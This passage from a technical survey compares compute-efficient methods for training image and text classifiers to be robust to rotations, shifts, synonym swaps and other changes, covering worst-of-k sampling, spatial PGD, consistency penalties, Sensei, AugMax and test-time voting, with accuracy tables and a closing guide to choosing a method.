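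The MNIST result looks more like a conflict between robustness to pixel-level attacks and robustness to transformations. Adversarial training against pixel-level attacks reduced accuracy under a grid search over shifts and rotations from 26.0% to 1.2%. For shifts alone, grid accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while for rotations alone it hardly changed.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to pixel attacks can in principle conflict with robustness to shifts. In their simplified problem, one pixel is a strong clue to the label and all the others are weak clues. A small pixel attack can overturn the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier robust to that attack should rely on the strong pixel. A shift can move the strong pixel and hide it among the others, so a classifier robust to shifts should ignore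 it. No classifier can do much better than guessing, averaged over the two attacks. Real images have many more clues, and the conflict is much milder. They found that training on several attacks usually lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training on each attack separately.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, report a steady trade-off between robustness to rotations and robustness to pixel attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Training with a wider range of random rotations reduced robustness to pixel attacks, and training with a stronger pixel attack made predictions change more often under rotation. They trained with random rotations of up to 180 degrees and tested on random rotations, so their results don't directly show the effect of worst-of-k sampling.

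| Training | Natural | Random rotation, up to 180° | Pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Both from the start | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Curriculum | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |
| Rotations first, then curriculum | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Training on both image transformations and pixel-level attacks from the start lowered natural accuracy by 25 points compared with pixel training alone. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, the drop was 0.2 points. The networks and training methods differ, but the most obvious reason for the gap is the range of rotation. A network can be fairly robust to both kinds of change when rotations stay within 30 degrees, but covering the full circle is much harder.

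Training a model against pixel attacks and rotations one after the other doesn't make it robust to both. When Kamath and colleagues followed pixel training with rotation training, accuracy under the pixel attack fell to zero. When they reversed the order, accuracy under rotation fell back to 33%.

Their curriculum instead increases both the rotation range and the limit on pixel changes each time the learning rate drops. The rotation range goes from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees, and the pixel limit goes from 2 to 4 to 8 levels out of 255. The first 75 epochs use the easiest setting. Most of the benefit seems to come from raising the pixel limit in stages. Doing only that, with rotations at 180 degrees throughout, gave 62.2% accuracy on unmodified images and 61.1% under rotation. Widening only the rotation range gave 58.1% and 55.5%, not much better than training on both at full strength from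 the start.

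## Other ways to spend the same compute

Worst-of-10 uses ten forward passes per image on a search and keeps only one result. A gradient search or a genetic search can use the same ten passes. An extra loss term can improve robustness more than the worst-of-10 search does, with less compute.

The options are easiest to compare in forward passes per image, counting a backward pass as two. An ordinary training step then takes 3 passes. Worst-of-10 takes 13, because it uses 10 forward passes to choose a copy and then runs that copy again in an ordinary training step. The table lists this count alongside grid accuracy for the CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues.

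| Training | Forward passes per image | Grid accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random augmentation | 3 | 58.3% |
| Random augmentation with a KL penalty | 6 | 73.5% |
| Spatial PGD, 5 steps | 13 | 69.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 13 | 71.2% |
| Worst-of-10 with a KL penalty | 16 | 77.5% |
| Spatial PGD, 5 steps, with a KL penalty | 16 | 78.9% |

A single random draw with a penalty beats worst-of-10 without one and uses less than half the compute, but its natural accuracy is lower (89.3% against 91.8%). Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 requires three more passes and improves the result by 6.3 points, far more than ten extra draws would.

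### Adding a consistency penalty

With a consistency penalty, the loss for an image x and its transformed copy x′ becomes L + λR, where L is the usual cross-entropy, R is the penalty and λ sets its strength. The KL and logit-pairing forms of R are

$$R_{\text{KL}}=\sum_j p_j(x')\,\ln\frac{p_j(x')}{p_j(x)},\qquad R_{\text{LP}}=\sum_j\big(z_j(x')-z_j(x)\big)^2$$

Here p_j is the probability that the network gives to label j, and z_j is its logit, or raw output.

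Suppose a network that classifies pictures as cat or dog assigns "cat" a probability of 90% for an upright cat and 60% for the same cat tilted. The KL penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. If the logits are 1.1 and −1.1 for the upright picture and 0.2 and −0.2 for the tilted one, the logit-pairing penalty is 1.6. Both penalties are zero when the two outputs match, even if both outputs are wrong, so the cross-entropy term is still needed to train the network to predict the correct label.

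Logit pairing also penalizes some differences that don't matter. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network leaves every probability unchanged, but the penalty is 10 under logit pairing and zero under KL.

#### Why a penalty helps

Yang and colleagues prove that, under the same kind of assumptions as in their theorem on natural accuracy, every classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss is consistent. If a classifier gives different outputs for different tilts of one picture, the worst of those outputs determines its worst-case loss on that picture, so using the best output for every tilt would lower that loss. Searching only among consistent classifiers therefore doesn't exclude any classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss.

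That alone doesn't explain the gain, since worst-case training should then produce a consistent classifier without the penalty. But in practice training stops well short of the true minimum, and a term that rewards consistency directly may get it closer. The KL penalty also provides more information per image, because it compares the probabilities of all the labels, while cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct one.

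The penalty and the search provide some of the same benefit. On CIFAR-10, KL adds 15 points to random augmentation but only 6 to worst-of-10. On SVHN, KL raises random augmentation from 82.6% to 90.7%, about the same as worst-of-10 without the penalty (90.4%), and raises worst-of-10 to 92.7%. Worst-of-10 gains most on CIFAR-100, where logit pairing, with unmodified images also in the loss, raises grid accuracy from 35.9% to 49.3%.

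#### Which form to use

The choice of draw seems to matter about as much as the choice of formula. The search can keep the draw with the highest loss, as worst-of-k normally does, or the one with the highest penalty. These are grid accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for ten draws.

| Penalty | Cross-entropy on | Draw with highest loss | Draw with highest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | Unmodified image | 76.2 | 77.3 |
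| Squared logit difference | Unmodified image | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Squared logit difference | Transformed copy | 75.9 | 77.1 |

Choosing draws by the penalty is 1.2 points better in two of the comparisons and makes no difference in the third. The search then needs the model's output for the unmodified image, which takes at most one extra forward pass. With draws chosen this way and the cross-entropy computed on the transformed copy, KL reached 77.5%, and its lead over the squared difference (77.1%) is barely larger than the standard error.

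With the KL penalty, using the unmodified image or the transformed copy in the cross-entropy term makes little difference (77.3% against 77.5%). A program that already trains on unmodified images can therefore keep its existing loss and add the penalty.

The strength λ is one more setting to tune, but since a wide range of strengths works well, a coarse search should be enough.

### Following the gradient in training

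Spatial PGD starts from one random transformation and follows the gradient to increase the loss. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the three transformation parameters. The backward pass can skip the weight gradients, which are about half its work, so it takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Five steps therefore take about as much compute as ten random draws, or about 15 draws if the implementation computes the weight gradients anyway.

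The next table compares the two searches by grid accuracy, in percent. The penalized CIFAR-100 networks also had unmodified images in the loss.

| Dataset | Worst-of-10 | Spatial PGD | Worst-of-10, logit pairing | Spatial PGD, logit pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 90.4 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 49.3 | 52.6 |

Without a penalty, spatial PGD is behind worst-of-k sampling on all three datasets, though by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. With logit pairing, it is ahead by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and level on SVHN. With the KL penalty, it is also ahead on CIFAR-10.

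This is odd, because gradient ascent is poor at finding rotations and shifts that fool a model. Engstrom and colleagues thought current gradient methods were not good enough to find the worst transformations for training, and they blamed the uneven loss surface for the weaker results of an earlier gradient-based defense.

The network can learn from moderately hard copies, so training doesn't need the worst transformation at every step. Each ascent starts at a random point and stops at a nearby peak in the loss, so the copies stay spread over the whole transformation set. Worst-of-10 picks the sampled copy with the highest loss, which may come from the same few extreme angles every time.

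The penalty may matter because a network can defeat a gradient search by making its loss flat around the points the search reaches while staying wrong elsewhere. The SVHN network trained with unpenalized spatial PGD looks a little like this, scoring 95.5% under a spatial PGD attack but 87.3% on the grid, three points below the network trained with worst-of-10. A penalty that ties every transformed copy to the unmodified image makes it harder for the network to be right at one angle and wrong at another. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested directly.

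Yang and colleagues list step sizes of 0.03 for shifts and 0.3 for rotation, following a setup in which each step is 1% of the limit, so the units would be pixels and degrees. If every step moves a parameter by exactly that much, five steps move the image at most 0.15 pixels along each axis and 1.5 degrees from a random start. That hardly seems enough to raise grid accuracy by 11 points over random augmentation, so the effective steps may have been larger. Logging how far the search moves from its starting point would help anyone copying these settings.

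### Letting each search build on the last

Worst-of-k discards each damaging setting after one update and may not draw a similar one again for many epochs. A search that stores the damaging setting can reuse it every epoch until the network handles it correctly.

Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a tool called Sensei, described in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. It borrows from fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by randomly changing inputs that have already proved interesting. For each training image, Sensei keeps a small population of transformed versions. In every epoch, it generates new versions by genetic search, which alters and recombines the transformation settings of earlier ones, and trains on the version with the highest loss. It starts the next epoch from that version.

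Gao and colleagues compared Sensei with random augmentation and worst-of-10 on 15 networks. The table shows each method's robust accuracy (in percent), averaged over the networks for each dataset. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and IMDB here contains images.

| Dataset | Networks | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 | Sensei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB | 4 | 73.3 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
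| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| IMDB | 2 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| SVHN | 2 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 80.2 |

Sensei beat worst-of-10 on all 15 networks, by 1.7 to 7.7 points and by 4.6 on average. The paper's abstract gives larger figures, up to 11.9% and 5.5% on average, but these results don't match them as either points or relative gains. The same table is good evidence for worst-of-10, which beat random augmentation on every network, by 9.6 points on average.

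A second version, Sensei-SA, skips augmentation for images where the network already seems robust. It reduced average training time by 25% and still improved robust accuracy. Worst-of-k training could skip its search for such images too. Each image takes 13 passes with the search and 3 without it, so skipping the search for about a third of the images would save the same 25%.

Gao and colleagues describe their search as complementary to the consistency penalty and suggest combining them. Since the penalty already reduces the gain from worst-of-10, the combined gain will probably be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

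#### A stronger search with little effect on training

Some guided searches do less well. Barbany Mayor's evolution strategy, with ten tries per step, did no better on MNIST than ten random draws. Volpi and Murino used evolutionary search on their sequences of color and contrast operations, and it helped far more in attacking networks than in training them.

Their search keeps ten sequences at a time. It favors those that lower accuracy most, splices pairs of them together at a random point, and replaces each operation with a random one 10% of the time. On an MNIST network, it took about 310 tries to find a sequence more damaging than 99.9% of random ones, while random search would need 1,000 on average. The worst five-operation sequence it found against the face detector left 17.4% of faces detected, compared with 51.6% for the worst sequence found in 15,000 random tries.

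In training, Volpi and Murino used 110 tries per evolutionary search and 100 per random search. The table shows the resulting accuracies in percent.

| Training data and test | Random search | Evolutionary search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, tested on SVHN | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST, tested on digits over photographs | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| MNIST, tested on USPS | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, worst sequence found by evolution | 86.7 | 91.3 |
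| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 photographs | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| CamVid, worst sequence found by evolution | 82.4 | 82.2 |

Only one difference is larger than 1.5 points, and in that case the three networks trained with random search differed from each other by about 5 points. One likely reason for the small differences is that 110 tries allow only ten rounds of evolution, and the MNIST search needed about 30 to do clearly better.

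Each of these searches also starts from new random sequences, whereas Sensei carries results over from earlier epochs. That memory may contribute more to Sensei's success than the genetic operations do. This would be easy to check with existing worst-of-k code by replacing one of ten random draws with the setting that was worst for that image in the previous epoch. The number of passes would stay the same, and for rotations and shifts the program would store three numbers per image.

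### Searching over mixtures of augmentations

A common approach to conditions that nobody can describe in advance, such as an unfamiliar kind of blur, is to train on a wide variety of image changes. AugMix runs an image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, then blends the results with each other and with the original in random proportions. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the operations random but chooses the proportions by gradient ascent on the loss.

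The gradient search therefore covers only four numbers, the three chain weights and the original image's share of the blend. The blend varies smoothly with these numbers even when the operations are not smooth, so the method is useful for combining operations that have no gradient. The program applies the operations first and then searches only over the blend.

An epoch of AugMax training took 5,264 seconds with five search steps, an early stopping rule and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, compared with 3,622 for AugMix, 2,669 for ordinary training and 37,162 for adversarial training on pixel changes. AugMax therefore takes about twice as long as ordinary training, which is well under the compute needed for worst-of-10 by the usual count.

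AugMax improved modestly on AugMix in benchmarks that measure average accuracy across 15 kinds of artificial damage to test images. On the CIFAR-10 version, it raised accuracy by between 0.9 points (ResNet-18) and 3.0 points (ResNeXt-29, the largest of three networks). On the ImageNet version, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.0%.

Part of this comes from a new normalization layer that AugMax also introduces. AugMax reports the layer's contribution separately for one network, a WideResNet-40-2.

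| Method | CIFAR-10, damaged images | CIFAR-100, damaged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix, ordinary normalization | 89.0% | 64.6% |
| AugMix, new normalization | 89.7% | 65.0% |
| AugMax, new normalization | 90.7% | 66.4% |

The search accounts for 0.9 points of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. The layer accounts for most of the rest. Cutting the search from ten steps to five lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.2 points.

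Wang, Xiao and colleagues made more of the augmentation adversarial, and their result is more important for anyone designing a search. These are accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| What the search controls | Unmodified images | Damaged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Blending proportions (AugMax) | 78.5 | 64.0 |
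| Settings of the operations, such as angles and shifts | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Both | 56.6 | 38.7 |

Searching over the settings of the operations did worse than choosing them at random, and searching over everything did worse than ordinary training, which used only random flips and shifts. In studies of rotations and shifts, by contrast, searching over angles helped a great deal, but those studies tested the same transformations they trained on. Here the test images had other kinds of damage, so variety in training probably mattered more. A gradient search over whole chains of operations may also produce images too distorted to learn from.

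AugMax helps somewhat with rotations and shifts, but if the transformation is known, training on it directly is better. Against a worst-of-10 attack on CIFAR-10, a network trained with AugMax scored 63.2%, compared with 54.3% for AugMix and 30.3% for ordinary training. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, a network trained with plain random rotations and shifts scored 79.9% against the same kind of attack.

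### Searching once or at every step

Some changes, such as replacing words in a text with synonyms, have no numerical parameters. Synonym replacement shows how random and guided search compare when the number of options is enormous. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) lets a program replace up to 10% of the words in a passage. A short sentence from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, has about 28 allowed versions on average. A passage from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, has about 10^25, and a full film review from the IMDB collection has about 10^64.

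One study compared offline and online searches for altered texts. The offline search generates them once, before the final training run. The online search generates new ones at every training step, against the current network, as worst-of-k does. The study's online random method is worst-of-1,000, with unmodified texts making up half of each batch.

The guided method, best-first search, hides one word at a time to see which position affects the output most, then tries the synonyms for that word. An IMDB review has about 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so choosing a position and then a synonym takes about 101 passes, compared with about 350 for trying every replacement. The search also keeps a ranked list of partly altered texts, so it can return to an earlier one when further changes to the current one don't help.

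The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with training time in parentheses as a multiple of ordinary fine-tuning. TextFooler is an older guided search. Every test used both guided searches, with up to 2,000 passes per text.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB reviews | BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.5 (1) | 41.2 (1) | 50.0 (1) |
| Offline, 8 random versions | 83.3 (5.4) | 60.9 (8.0) | 61.3 (9.3) |
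| Offline, best-first search | 84.6 (5.4) | 54.3 (60) | 62.3 (63) |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random versions | 84.9 (15) | 68.5 (249) | 66.0 (280) |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 (3.9) | 67.4 (58) | 65.3 (28) |
| Online, best-first search | 85.3 (21) | 78.9 (271) | 68.7 (216) |

With a compute budget of about ten times ordinary training, eight random versions per text are the clear choice on the two datasets with long passages. All eight are added to the training data, without running the network to choose among them. On IMDB, this beats the offline guided search by 6.6 points in less than a seventh of the time. The offline search finds weaknesses in a network that is about to change, so its computation is largely wasted.

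Searching for adversarial versions online, as the model trains, works better but takes far more compute. TextFooler gives about the same robustness as the worst of 1,000 random versions in a quarter of the time on IMDB and a tenth on BoolQ, partly because the random method always runs all 1,000 passes. On SST-2, where there are only a few dozen versions to try, all the methods score within 2 points of each other.

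The 10-point lead of online best-first search over online random search on IMDB is probably inflated, because the test uses the same best-first search as the training. Ivgi and Berant also tested both networks with a genetic attack that neither was trained on, and the lead fell to 2.3 points (81.9% against 79.6%). Against random sampling, the two networks were equal at 87.0%. The lead held up better on BoolQ, where it was 2.8 points under the genetic attack.

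Offline search is still common for images. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) applied fuzz testing to networks for four image datasets, using changes such as brightness, fog, rain and blur. They collected altered images that a trained network misclassified, then retrained the network on some of them. A coverage criterion, which measures how much new behavior an image triggers inside the network, guided each search.

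Retraining raised accuracy on held-out altered images by 77.5 points on average and lowered accuracy on the original test set by only 0.4 points. Both numbers make the method look better than it is. The altered images are by definition ones that the first network got wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at about zero. The search also started from test images, so retraining probably used altered versions of the same images later used to measure accuracy on the original test set.

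The seven criteria gave broadly similar gains, but the average search took about two hours with the fastest and more than two days with the slowest. More elaborate guidance added very little. The experiments don't include random augmentation or worst-of-k, so we can't tell from them whether guidance was worth the compute at all.

### Spending compute at test time

A practitioner can also leave training unchanged and use more compute for each prediction. In the voting method of Engstrom and colleagues, the network labels copies of the test image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and each label counts as one vote. The table gives grid accuracy in percent with and without voting, and its angles are the largest rotations used in training.

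| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.8 | 7.9 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random augmentation, 30° | 58.9 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Random augmentation, 40° | 61.7 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 47.0 |
| Worst-of-10, 30° | 69.2 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | 71.2 | 81.5 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

On CIFAR-10, voting raises the grid accuracy of worst-of-10 training with the wider range by 10 points, to 81.5%. It also helps random augmentation, which takes less compute to train. Random augmentation up to 40 degrees reaches 76.5% with voting, 5 points above the best worst-of-10 network without voting. On ImageNet, where random augmentation worked poorly, voting doesn't close the gap with worst-of-10 training.

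Voting works when the errors around an image are isolated. Suppose the network is wrong on 20% of the nearby transformations and we take a majority vote over 11 of them. The chance that at least six are wrong is only 1.2%. If the network is wrong on 60% of them, the chance of a wrong majority rises to 75%, which is higher than the chance that a single answer is wrong, so voting can do harm. For the ordinary network, voting lowered grid accuracy on MNIST from 26.0% to 18.8% and natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 80.4%.

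The wider training range matters because the rotations from the attack and the vote add up. If an attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees, voting can rotate it by 15 more, and a network trained only up to 30 degrees was not trained on images rotated by 45. On MNIST, voting slightly lowered grid accuracy for both networks trained up to 30 degrees and raised it for both trained up to 40.

Each vote takes a forward pass, so using ten votes adds nine passes to every prediction. The search in a CIFAR-10 training run like that of Yang and colleagues takes about 51 million passes, so voting uses more compute than the search after about 5.7 million predictions. Random votes also give an attacker who can resubmit a picture a new chance each time. Voting over a fixed set of small rotations and shifts would avoid this.

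#### Undoing the transformation first

Another use of test-time compute is to estimate how far an image is tilted and turn it back before classifying it. Yang and colleagues trained one ResNet-32 to predict the rotation and shifts and a second to classify the corrected image. They report a grid accuracy of 83.1% on CIFAR-10, higher than any penalized network. But to avoid transforming the image twice, their test subtracted the predicted transformation from the true one and applied only the remainder to the original image. A deployed system has neither the true transformation nor the original image, so it would have to transform the already transformed image. Accuracy was 44.9% when the test did the same.

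Building symmetry into the network's layers is more dependable. A network designed to handle quarter turns and mirror images, trained with random augmentation, reached 71.6% on the CIFAR-10 grid. An ordinary network trained with worst-of-10 scored about the same on the grid, but the symmetric network had higher natural accuracy (93.1% against 91.8%). An ordinary network trained with random augmentation and a KL penalty did slightly better on the grid, at 73.5%, and the penalty also works for changes like snow that have no convenient symmetry.

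### Choosing a method

Except where noted, the table below assumes that the transformation is known and the goal is worst-case accuracy. Compute is given relative to an ordinary training step. The advice for transformations with up to three parameters is based mostly on small convolutional networks from 2019, and the advice for four to ten parameters on a single project, so a short comparison on validation images is worthwhile before a long run.

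| Parameters of the transformation | Gradient available? | Training budget | Suggested method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to three | Not needed | About 2 times | One random draw with a KL penalty |
| One to three | No | About 5 times | Worst-of-10 with a KL penalty |
| One to three | Yes | About 5 times | Five steps of spatial PGD with a KL penalty |
| Four to ten | Not needed | About 5 times or more | Genetic search that carries each image's worst setting into the next epoch |
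| Unknown changes, many possible operations | Only for the blend | About 2 times | AugMax |
| Many discrete choices, such as synonyms | No | Up to 10 times | Several random versions of each example, generated once |
| Many discrete choices, such as synonyms | No | 30 times or more | Guided search at every step |
| Rotations and shifts, with compute to spare at test time | Not needed | Any of the above | Add voting, and train on a wider range than the test |
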